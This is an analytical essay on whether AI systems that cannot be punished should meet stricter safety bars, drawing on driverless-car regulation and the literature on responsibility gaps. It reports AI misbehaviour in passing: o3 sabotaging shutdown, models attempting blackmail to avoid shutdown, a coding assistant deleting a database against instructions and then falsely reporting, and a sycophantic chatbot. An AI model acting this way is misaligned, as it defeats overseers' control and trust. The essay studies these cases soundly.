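# Does the absence of punishability justify stricter safety margins for AI systems?

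## The argument and its terms

An agent is punishable when blame, penalties or threats directed at it can serve their purpose or have their intended effect. Adult humans generally are punishable. When a driver, a doctor or an official does harm, other people can blame, fine, dismiss or jail them. Many writers on artificial intelligence hold that AI systems are not punishable, and some of them conclude that an AI system should have to perform better than a human at the same task before anyone may use it. The question comes up wherever AI systems take over decisions that can hurt people, as in driving, medicine, lending and public administration.

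In California, a driver speeds up to get through a yellow light and hits a pedestrian in the crosswalk, breaking her leg. At the same intersection, a driverless taxi does the same and breaks another pedestrian's leg.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles uses a nearly identical case as an example in its guidance on licence actions. The department would consider suspending the human driver's licence, and it regards revocation as warranted if the driver saw the pedestrian before accelerating. A previously clean record does not protect the driver. The hearing officer weighs the degree of negligence, the driver's attitude, the likelihood of a repeat and the probable deterrent effect of a penalty. The driver may also face prosecution in the criminal courts. In milder cases, a driver who injures someone while breaking one of several listed traffic rules commits an infraction under section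 21971 of the California Vehicle Code. If a court finds that reckless driving caused a fracture, the penalties it can impose under section 23105 of the same code include 30 days to six months in a county jail, a fine of $220 to $1,000, or both.

In California, a driverless taxi has no driver to summon, so a police officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Officers have had this power since 1 July 2026 according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, though a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives the start date as 1 January. The notice carries no specified penalty, and Assembly staff found it unclear what, if anything, the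 DMV would do on receiving one. The DMV can, however, cut the size of the company's fleet, limit its hours or territory, require a human minder in the car, or suspend or revoke the operating permit. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes human drivers and driverless cars as operating in "two different legal realities".

Something close to this pair of crashes happened to a single victim. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet. The DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.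 According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the charge concerned a report to the federal safety regulator that left out the dragging, so the fine was for what people at Cruise did after the crash and not for the injury.

### The IBM slide

The popular form of the argument comes from a training slide attributed to IBM: "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..." People usually date the slide to 1979, but the evidence for that date is thin.

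Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet by @bumblebike, which he believes was its first appearance online. The tweet's author gave the source as internal IBM training from 1979. Willison heard that someone had found the page among their father's work documents. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, but this proves little because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never went to the archive. Still, the 1979 date rests on one person's word. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no source. The slide may well be genuine, and the argument does not depend on its age.

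The slide's lower line does not follow from its upper line without a further premise, roughly that only those whom others can hold accountable should make management decisions. The lower line also bans machines from making these decisions at all, while most people who use the argument today would let a machine decide if it met a higher standard than a person has to meet.

The word "accountable" is also ambiguous. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) points out that a company can log what a system perceived and decided, which makes the system accountable in roughly the way that good bookkeeping makes a firm's finances accountable. She denies that this makes the system answerable for anything. Masley's blog post against the slide, *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, takes the slide to mean that nobody can *socially punish* a computer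 for a bad decision. Masley's sense of the word is the one relevant to safety margins, and "punishability" is a less ambiguous name for it.

### Sanctions, advance requirements and deterrence

A sanction is a loss that someone imposes on a person or company because of something they did, such as a fine, damages, dismissal, loss of a licence or prison. An advance requirement is a rule that a person or company must meet before starting an activity. For example, a driving test is an advance requirement, while the suspension of a driver's licence after a crash is a sanction.

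Companies that run driverless cars face both kinds of rule. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver aboard and then without one before it can apply to carry the public commercially. Each phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

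One measure can be both a sanction and an advance requirement. In November 2026 California's DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after, among other incidents, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The ban is a sanction because it costs the company money for what its cars did. It is also an advance requirement, since Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they may return to the freeways.

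Deterrence is the reduction of harm that comes about because agents foresee sanctions and act to avoid them. For example, a driver may stop at a yellow light for fear of losing their licence. Bryson holds that deterrence is the main purpose of law. She writes that the law keeps order mainly by making the consequences of wrongdoing clear beforehand, though people tend to think that courts exist to compensate victims. Her example is the very large award that an American court made to a woman whom McDonald's coffee had badly burned. On Bryson's reading, the woman did not need the money, but a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler.

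Deterrence is only one way a sanction can reduce harm. Suspending a licence also takes a dangerous driver off the road, even if the driver does not care about the suspension. The California DMV lists the two considerations separately, as the likelihood of recurrence and the probable deterrent effect. The distinction matters for machines because a regulator can take a self-driving car off the road whether or not the system driving it can care.

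### The argument in five premises

A performance bar is the highest rate of error or harm at which someone may use a system. The safety margin is how much stricter the bar is for an AI system than for a human doing the same task. If human drivers could keep their licences with up to two injuries per million miles, and driverless cars were allowed at most one, the margin would be one injury per million miles, or a factor of two.

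The argument then runs as follows.

1. No one can punish an AI system: blame, penalties and threats cannot have their intended point or effect on it.
2. No one can adequately punish anybody else in its place, whether that is the developer (the organisation that builds the system), the deployer (the one that puts it to use) or an individual who works for either.
3. Punishability makes agents safer, or else it is something that society owes to victims.
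4. A stricter performance bar for AI systems must make up for the loss.
5. The gain from the stricter bar exceeds the cost of delay, meaning the harm that people suffer while a useful system waits for permission.

Therefore an AI system should have to meet a stricter performance bar than a human doing the same task.

People often conflate premises 1 and 2, and so leave out premise 2. A hammer can't be punished either, but that worries nobody because the person using it can be held responsible. The worry about AI needs both premises. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gaps" for cases in which both seem to hold and no person can fairly bear the moral responsibility.

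Premise 3 joins two claims with "or", and they lead to different arguments. The claim that punishability makes agents safer is a prediction about behaviour, which crash records or hospital data could in principle confirm or refute. The claim that victims are owed a punishable wrongdoer is a moral one, and it could be true even if punishment never prevented an injury. On the safety claim, the margin should match the protection lost with the threat of punishment. The moral claim provides no such obvious measure, because setting a margin from it would require converting the lack of a punishable wrongdoer into a number of injuries.

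Premise 4 concerns the remedy. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still prefer another response, such as larger fines on companies or compulsory insurance. Premise 5 concerns whether the remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Bryson defends premise 1 at length but rejects premise 2. She thinks holding the people and companies that use AI accountable is quite easy, easier than it is within an ordinary human organisation, and that whoever chooses to let a system act on its own should pay the fine or go to jail. Masley grants that nobody can socially punish a computer but thinks this hardly matters, because punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour and engineers have a much better one in rewriting the offending system. This objection challenges the safety half of premise 3 but doesn't address the concern that victims are owed something.

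### Three meanings of "stricter"

People who call for stricter treatment of AI may be asking for a lower permitted harm rate, a heavier burden of proof, or closer monitoring after release. Only the first is a safety margin in the sense just defined.

The burden of proof is how much evidence a regulator demands that a system has met the bar, wherever the bar is set. Suppose the bar is one injury per million miles, and injuries occur independently at a constant rate. A car whose true rate is exactly at the bar has a probability of e^(−n) of driving *n* million miles without injuring anyone. To keep that probability below 5 per cent, so that a car at or above the permitted rate would rarely pass by luck, the regulator must require about 3 million injury-free miles. Keeping it below 1 per cent takes about 4.6 million miles, which raises the burden of proof without changing the bar. If the regulator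 instead keeps the 5 per cent test and halves the permitted rate, the requirement rises to about 6 million miles because the bar is stricter. A company told only to "drive further" cannot tell whether the regulator has changed the bar or the burden of proof.

California requires 50,000 test miles in advance, but that is far too few to establish a low injury rate. By the same arithmetic, 50,000 miles without an injury would rule out, at the 5 per cent level, only rates above roughly one per 17,000 miles, so most of the proof has to come from the safety case.

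Closer monitoring helps people notice sooner when a system falls short, but it doesn't change the standard or the burden of proof. Under California's 2018 rules, companies with full deployment permits did not have to send the DMV their crash data, and the department learned of cars stranded in traffic from social media and the news. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the 2026 rules require companies to report each such stoppage, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, along with data on crashes, system failures and miles driven. Private motorists file nothing like this. Masley counts it in computers' favour that they live in a "totalitarian surveillance state".

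The three demands also have different drawbacks. A lower permitted rate keeps out a system that is only as good as a human until somebody improves it. A heavier burden of proof can delay even an excellent system while evidence accumulates. Monitoring need not delay any system, but it allows some harm to happen first.

### Stricter than whom?

A safety margin also has to be measured from a baseline, and "human performance" can mean at least three things. The average human is a statistical benchmark, total harm divided by total activity, including that of people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted. The careful and competent human is a standard for how a person ought to perform, which British law applies to both human drivers and self-driving vehicles. The best human is the top performer in the field, such as the specialist to whom other doctors send their hardest cases.

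The choice of which human drivers to compare against can matter more than the size of the margin. Suppose a hundred drivers all cover the same distance. Ninety are careful and cause one injury per million miles each, while the other ten drive drunk or look at their phones and cause eleven. The average is two injuries per million miles, though no driver has that rate. Suppose also that the best few careful drivers cause only one injury per two million miles, which barely changes the average. A driverless car that causes one injury per million miles is then twice as safe as the average driver, as safe as a typical careful driver, and half as safe as the best. Its maker can truthfully advertise a factor of two over the average driver, and critics can truthfully reply that it has no margin over a typical careful one. A car that causes one and a half injuries per million miles would beat the average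 and still be more dangerous than nine drivers in ten.

The safety standard for humans is seldom a number. Licensing authorities test learners for basic competence and then judge conduct when something goes wrong. They do not measure a learner's injury rate, and could not, since most learners have yet to injure anyone. The California DMV counts drivers as negligent if they fail to use the care expected of them to avoid accidents, and lapses of attention or judgement can be enough. Anyone who wants an AI system to be safer than "a human is allowed to be" therefore has to work out what rate of harm that standard of conduct implies. The average rate among drivers is not a suitable substitute, because it includes drivers who broke the standard despite the threat of a sanction.

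## Whether an AI system can be punished

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a shopping program built as an art project. Its makers gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and a gallery exhibited what it bought. The purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities eventually returned the program with everything it had bought except the drugs. Abbott and Sarch (2019) begin *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* with this episode and ask whether criminal law could ever apply to a machine. The seizure stopped the shopping for a while but had no other effect on the program, which could not feel regret or learn to expect another seizure.

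Premise 1 of the argument for a safety margin is that nobody can punish an AI system. But punishment has several purposes, and a machine could be a suitable target for some and not others. The legal scholars Abbott and Sarch list the usual ones: to give wrongdoers what they deserve, deter them or others from future offences, keep them from offending while they are locked up, reform them, and express society's condemnation of what they did.

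The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as a consequence normally considered unpleasant that a legal authority intentionally imposes on an offender for breaking a legal rule. Detaining a dangerous person before any conviction falls outside this definition, even though it may protect the public just as well as prison does. Most of what people now do to faulty AI systems also falls outside it.

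### Desert

Many people think the state should punish a murderer even if doing so prevents no further harm. Abbott and Sarch describe a killer whose crime is decades old, who is now too infirm to reoffend, and whose sentence will remain secret. A retributivist, someone who holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment for its own sake, still sees a reason to punish him. A comparable case for AI is a delivery robot that ran someone over years ago and now sits in a warehouse with its battery removed, where nobody will ever find out what happens to it. Few people would think the robot deserves to be smashed for what it did.

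An agent deserves punishment only if it is culpable, and culpability normally requires the capacity to weigh reasons. Infancy and insanity are legal defences because the defendant lacks that capacity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that the agent must be able to suffer, in a way that would trouble onlookers if they learned they had punished it for something it didn't do. His example is an airborne weapon, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that nobody can punish the weapon if it cannot suffer, but that if it can, sending it to war puts another vulnerable being at risk, which defeats the purpose of sending a machine in a soldier's place.

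The philosopher Zac Cogley rejects both halves of this dilemma in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He thinks a useful military robot would have to learn from criticism, because no fixed set of rules could cover everything that people do in a war. It would therefore need what he calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an act as wrong, records how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise how it rates its options. None of this requires pain. He argues that someone deserves blame when blaming them can serve its purposes, which include marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge a wrong and report that it was changing, so it would deserve blame. Cogley concedes that treatment which does no harm is not strictly punishment, and he writes "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot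 in a way that expresses condemnation.

Cogley's argument works better for blame than for desert in the retributivist's sense. It shows that criticising such a robot would be useful and perhaps fitting, but if the infirm murderer deserves a penalty, he deserves it whether or not it is useful. Cogley replies that if people want to punish only because they enjoy hurting wrongdoers, that counts against the desire. But a retributivist wants the offender to lose something that matters to him, in proportion to what he did, and she may take no pleasure in it. Cogley also admits that engineers could build the robot to revise itself as soon as someone told it about the mistake, which would make the punishment unnecessary.

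He says the robots he describes are a long way off. Present-day chatbots partly resemble them, since they often acknowledge a mistake when a user points it out and may avoid repeating it for the rest of the conversation. But the criticism does not normally change the underlying model, which can make the same mistake with the next user.

A court could find an AI system culpable on a less demanding test. According to Abbott and Sarch, the prevailing theory is that people are criminally culpable when their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. The same test could apply to a system that can take account of people's interests but acts as if they counted for too little. To decide whether the system intended an outcome, the court would ask whether the system was looking for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusting its behaviour accordingly. Abbott and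 Sarch imagine a self-driving car that hits pedestrians in order to reduce the shadows on the street, and they suspect it would count as hitting them intentionally.

However, they state explicitly that this is legal culpability, not moral responsibility. They also hold that AI systems are not conscious and have no well-being, so the rule against punishing anyone more than they deserve does not protect these systems. But if no punishment could be too harsh for a system, it is hard to see how the system could deserve any particular punishment.

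### Deterrence

A threat deters an agent only if the agent can foresee the penalty, would lose something by it, and can change its behaviour to avoid it. On the second condition, Bryson argues that jail, fines and disgrace work on people because humans, like other social species, have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Even a guppy will die of stress in isolation. A programmer can easily write software that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but a person's aversion to jail is part of the whole organism, while well-designed software consists of separate modules.

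Bryson imagines a robot fitted with a bomb that goes off once the robot has been alone for five minutes. Being alone would then be far more destructive to the robot than ten minutes of loneliness is to a human, but the robot would not necessarily have any motive to seek company. She asks which component would care if the robot were a smartphone: the navigation, the alarm clock or the address book.

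Bryson thinks it would be wrong to build in a real aversion even if engineers could, because manufacturers would be making and selling something that can suffer. She also expects that companies would use such a machine to evade their own responsibilities, and that this harm would far outweigh any benefit.

In 2018 she wrote that no existing AI minded being turned off, and that any machine that did would do so because of its designers' decisions. Since then, AI systems have behaved as if they minded, though nobody chose to make them do so. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. A system pursuing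 almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone switches the system off, so it may resist shutdown without feeling fear.

Arbel and colleagues, two lawyers and a philosopher, base deterrence on this kind of goal-seeking. An AI agent planning a poetry reading has to choose a venue, work around schedule conflicts and try something else when a plan fails, so it already adjusts to obstacles and setbacks. A legal penalty is another setback, and a competent agent that knows about it will avoid the prohibited act if the penalty would hinder its goal more than the act would advance it. On this account, a "goal" is a pattern of behaviour, and the agent does not have to feel anything when its goal is thwarted. They note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins.

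This is a good answer to Bryson's claim that penalties can only work through something like human suffering, but it doesn't settle whether penalties would deter present systems. Suppose an agent would gain *g* from a prohibited shortcut, but would lose *L* with probability *p* if it took the shortcut. Refraining is better for the agent only if *pL* is greater than *g*. If the agent's only goal is to finish today's task and it stops running afterwards, *L* is zero for a fine imposed next year. Much the same is true of a system that only steers a car, because nothing in its task refers to courts or fines.

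An agent with more lasting goals can also keep *pL* small by hiding what it did, which reduces *p*. In other experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. A strong aversion to penalties could therefore make a system more dangerous, so even people who doubt that machines can suffer have a reason not to build one in.

There is little direct evidence that penalties deter AI systems. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models face shifting legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to watch the models adapt. This shows that a model can respond to a penalty when presented with one, but not that a model working on another task would take the penalty into account unprompted and hold back.

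### Which copy to sanction

A penalty deters only if it reaches the agent that made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. The authorities therefore need to know whether the twins share their goals, and should treat them as one agent if they do and as two if they don't.

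It is much harder to identify the culprit when it is software. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the version of the assistant that authorised one of the connections.

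Suppose a court wanted to punish the assistant in this story. If all eighteen copies share a goal, deleting the guilty one hardly hinders that goal, since the other seventeen can still pursue it. If each copy has its own goal, deleting all eighteen punishes seventeen that may have done nothing wrong.

The court could not simply treat the model's weights, the learned numbers that govern its behaviour, as the offender. Two sessions running on the same weights may be working towards opposite ends for different users. Some goals also belong to a particular holder. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will act to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, this will reduce the risk only if a model's goals belong to its weights.

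A developer may also change an agent's weights, instructions and memory one after another until it is unclear whether the original agent still exists. Examining a model's internals cannot settle these questions, because researchers can read the numbers but mostly cannot say what they mean. Two copies may also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Arbel and colleagues propose using law to create an agent that can be punished, rather than looking for one in the software. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It would hold money and computing power, authorise its actions with a digital certificate, and pay damages from its own assets. AI managers that needed those assets would have reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. On this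 theory, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that a court could fine.

The scheme avoids many philosophical questions, but it relies on a prediction about companies that do not yet exist. It also suits some systems much better than others. An AI that runs a business for years might come to protect its assets and so respond to the threat of losing them, whereas software that drives a taxi has no use for assets.

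### Incapacitation and reform

Masley would rather rewrite a faulty system than punish it, and asks readers to imagine an employer treating staff the way companies treat software. When an employee named Martha keeps saying incorrect things, someone performs neurosurgery on her to fix the problem. When a few of a company's 20 million representatives give callers terrible advice, the company kills and replaces all 20 million. Doing this to people would be evil, but it would change behaviour far more reliably than disapproval does.

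Incapacitation and reform require much less of their target than desert and deterrence do. Someone can incapacitate a system if they can find and stop it, and reform it if they can change it and check that the change worked. Both can work on present AI systems as long as someone has control of them because, as with a suspended licence, it does not matter whether the target minds.

Masley's main example is driving. He suggests that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's cars do over the same distance, and says that many drivers do not stop. He adds that someone who kills a person while driving drunk in Florida can eventually drive again if they have no earlier drink-driving offence. The figure for animals, if it is right, is good evidence that the cars are better at avoiding animals, but it does not show how much of that came from correcting the cars after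 accidents and how much from building them well in the first place.

The distinction matters because correction comes after the harm. Courts also sentence drivers after the harm, but the threat of a sentence exists from a new driver's first day. Suppose a software fault injures one person per 2 million miles in a fleet that drives 1 million miles a day. The fault then causes an average of one injury every two days, so the expected total is five if the company takes ten days to repair it and fifty if it takes a hundred. A successful repair removes the fault from every car at once, which no court can do with human drivers, but until then the whole fleet has the fault.

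Arbel and colleagues give an example from outside driving. One version of ChatGPT had learned from its training rewards to please its users, to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas and reinforcing suicidal thoughts. That version dates from 25 April 2025, and OpenAI published an account of what it had missed a week later, on 2 May. This was faster than a criminal court would usually act, but the threat of retraining had not protected the people who used the chatbot in the meantime.

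Punishment also requires someone to notice the fault. Masley observes that a driverless car prominently displays its maker's brand, whereas a human driver can drive away before anyone reads the number plate. Faults in less visible systems are harder to detect. In a 2025 incident that Arbel and colleagues cite, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to make no changes, then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. The company would almost certainly have noticed the deletion anyway, but if the assistant had altered only a few records, its own report would have been an unreliable way to discover the change.

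Retraining is also less exact than the comparison with neurosurgery suggests. Developers show a model examples of good and bad behaviour and hope that it generalises as they intended. Arbel and colleagues compare this to training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. Similarly, a retrained system may pass every test that resembles the original accident but fail in a situation that nobody thought to test.

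The greatest weakness in Masley's reply is that it depends on the owner being willing to make the correction. He expects even minor bad publicity to cost a company a lot of money, which gives it a strong incentive to improve. That will sometimes be enough, but publicity can also give a company a reason to conceal what happened, as Cruise did in its report to the federal regulator. Repairs and withdrawing a popular product also cost money, so owners have less reason to look for faults if they have no sanction to fear. Correcting machines therefore depends partly on punishing the companies that own them.

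Some systems may have no owner within reach. Abbott and Sarch note that a program running on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers, could be very hard to deactivate. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They model their response on the arrest of ships. When a shipowner is in another country or hides behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly take an ownerless AI's funds or "arrest" its software. Leibo and colleagues call this "sanctionability without suffrage". The software need not be capable of remorse, but the court must be able to get hold of it, including any copies.

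### Public condemnation

The state uses a conviction to tell an offender that the act was wrong and to show victims that it takes the wrong seriously. The message to the offender has little effect on present AI systems. A language model can summarise a judgment against it accurately, but the judgment won't change how it behaves in later sessions unless somebody retrains it or includes the judgment in its input again. The message to victims does not depend on what the machine understands, so it is the best remaining argument for putting a machine on trial.

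Abbott and Sarch test the argument on what they call "Hard AI Crime", where a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no human is criminally at fault. In their example, an AI that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) had proposed direct criminal liability for AI as one of three models, partly by analogy with corporate crime. Abbott and Sarch agree that a court could make sense of convicting an AI.

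Abbott and Sarch consider several ways to convict an AI. A court could attribute the guilty mind of a developer or user to the AI, but in the Harvard case there is no guilty mind to attribute. Legislators could create offences that require no guilty mind, though a conviction would then carry less condemnation because it would no longer imply fault. Courts could also develop tests for an AI's own intention and knowledge, which Abbott and Sarch consider possible but far from ready. They also suggest that a court might convict an AI without punishing it, since a conviction does not require the defendant to experience anything as unpleasant.

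In the end they advise against all of this. Convicting a machine could suggest that it is an actor equal to a human, and granting it legal personhood for a trial could lead to it gaining rights later. They doubt that Hard AI Crime is common enough to justify such drastic changes, and they prefer modest ones to the law that applies to people.

Victims might still find some satisfaction in a machine's conviction, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) raises the open question of how much the public wants to punish AI. But as Abbott and Sarch say, popularity does not make a practice just. A public inquiry is also a simpler way to affirm that a victim's death mattered. It can establish what happened, name the failures and say that the death should not have occurred, without needing a defendant.

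### How much of premise 1 is true

Premise 1 is right that present systems cannot deserve punishment. It is also mostly right that they cannot be deterred, with an untested exception for agents that have lasting goals and know what they stand to lose. But it wrongly implies that nothing done to a machine can serve the purposes of punishment. An owner can incapacitate a faulty system more completely than a prison can incapacitate a person, and can sometimes reform it more thoroughly. Condemning a system can serve only as a message to other people. In the safety version of the argument, the main thing missing is restraint before the first injury. A safety margin would have to make up for that and for the injuries that occur before a repair.

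Evidence that AI systems were conscious, or had interests of their own, would reopen the question of whether they can deserve punishment. It would also bring back Sparrow's dilemma and Bryson's objection, since companies would then be selling things that can suffer. Evidence that punishment deters AI systems would have to be behavioural. Researchers could give long-running agents budgets of computing power, fine some of them for breaking a rule, and test whether agents that had only learned of the fines broke it less often without getting better at hiding violations. Incapacitation and reform, however, could become harder to achieve if capable systems spread in copies that no owner or court can recall.

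## Whether people and companies can be punished in its place

The threat of punishment cannot deter a driverless taxi, but a court can fine the company that runs it, and the company may then work harder to find faults. According to Premise 2, such sanctions are not an adequate substitute for punishing the machine. The best-known argument for this premise comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn.

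### Control and foresight

Matthias begins with the ordinary view that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The maker of a conventional machine usually meets both conditions, because the maker sets the rules it operates by. If a lift falls because its cable was too weak, the engineer chose that cable and could have checked the load.

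A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) discusses Matthias's example of a lift system that learns to reduce waiting times. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually settle into the best pattern, but it cannot predict what the lift will do in a particular situation. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer or the operator for behaviour that neither could predict or control. The machine is not a fit subject for blame either, so nobody is responsible.

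Sparrow also argues that nobody can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose its own targets. The officer who launched it is not to blame either, because the officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish the weapon. Sparrow thinks an army may kill in war only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths, so he wants a ban on such weapons. A safety margin would not satisfy him, because a more accurate weapon would still make some mistakes, and nobody would be to blame for them.

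The weak step in Matthias's argument is inferring that a risk is unforeseeable because the action is unpredictable. The lift's manufacturer cannot predict which floor the lift will wait at, but it can foresee that the doors might open onto an empty shaft and fit a lock that prevents this whatever the software learns. Similarly, a company that makes driverless cars knows that its software will fail to detect some pedestrians, though not which ones. It can estimate how often this will happen, and it decides whether to release the car anyway. People can blame the company for that decision even if nobody could have predicted the particular crash.

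### Harm without carelessness

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but does not find them very worrying. In his view they arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who negligently releases a dangerous vehicle is to blame for the harm it does, however autonomous the vehicle is, so engineers still have a reason to take care.

In a reply to Königs, Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. Nobody who understands the word "calamity" can say that one has happened but doesn't matter. He may be right, but this doesn't show how serious the problem is. A pothole is also a problem by definition, though a minor one, and premise 2 requires a problem serious enough to justify keeping useful systems out of use.

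Champagne also argues that engineers cannot "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does. Another philosopher, Huzeyfe Demirtas, had compared using an AI weapon to shooting an arrow, arguing that a soldier who took every reasonable precaution would not be responsible if the arrow still killed a bystander. Champagne instead compares the weapon to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that can change direction when they like. He asks whether anyone would give the police such a gun.

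The revolver example seems to support Königs. If a police chief issued guns whose bullets selected their own targets, and one of them killed a passer-by, most people would blame the chief. Issuing the guns was reckless because the chief could not have predicted who would die.

Champagne also restricts his claim to machines with something like free will, and says nobody has built one yet. Present systems therefore create no responsibility gaps by his test.

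Some harms remain for which nobody is to blame, but human activity produces those too. If a careful driver has a heart attack without warning and hits a cyclist, nobody deserves punishment. The gap specific to machines is limited to cases in which a human who did the same thing would have been at fault, but nobody behind the machine was. Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and injures a cyclist because of a software error that even careful testing would have missed. A human driver who did the same would probably have been negligent, but the car's makers were not.

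### Answering for harm without deserving blame

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, which a person has when others can reasonably ask them to justify what they did. On his account, a person must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused it and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that type.

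His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. In this version, engineers wrote the code, a team tested it, compliance staff checked it against the rules, designers decided which warnings to display, and someone was using the vehicle. Many of these people must answer for the accident because they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it.

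Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that even the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect badly on his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, people can meet the obligation he describes by explaining themselves, and he accepts that anyone who took due care is not to blame. Many people could therefore owe the victim an explanation even though a court could not fairly punish any of them. This makes Kiener's argument more useful to victims who want answers than to anyone who relies on the threat of punishment to prevent the next accident.

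*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. It also describes two situations that people could mistake for a responsibility gap. In the first, someone steps in chewing gum and may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did is still to blame. In the second, several people are responsible, and it is difficult to work out how much blame each deserves. The example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed.

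In both cases someone is morally responsible, so neither is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. But a prosecutor who cannot find the culprit or prove who did what cannot punish anyone, so Premise 2 can still be true in practice.

Conversely, a court can order a company to pay when nobody there deserves blame. That may be enough for the safety version of the argument, but not for victims who want a wrongdoer punished. If nobody deserves the punishment they want, the result is what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap".

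### Attribution without legal personhood

A court can hold someone liable for what an AI system does without treating the system as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts attribute the system's conduct to the people and companies that use it, as they already do with human agents. Under American agency law, a principal who gives an agent broad discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. An employer is likewise liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job. American statutes on electronic contracts also let software bind a company to a deal that no human has reviewed.

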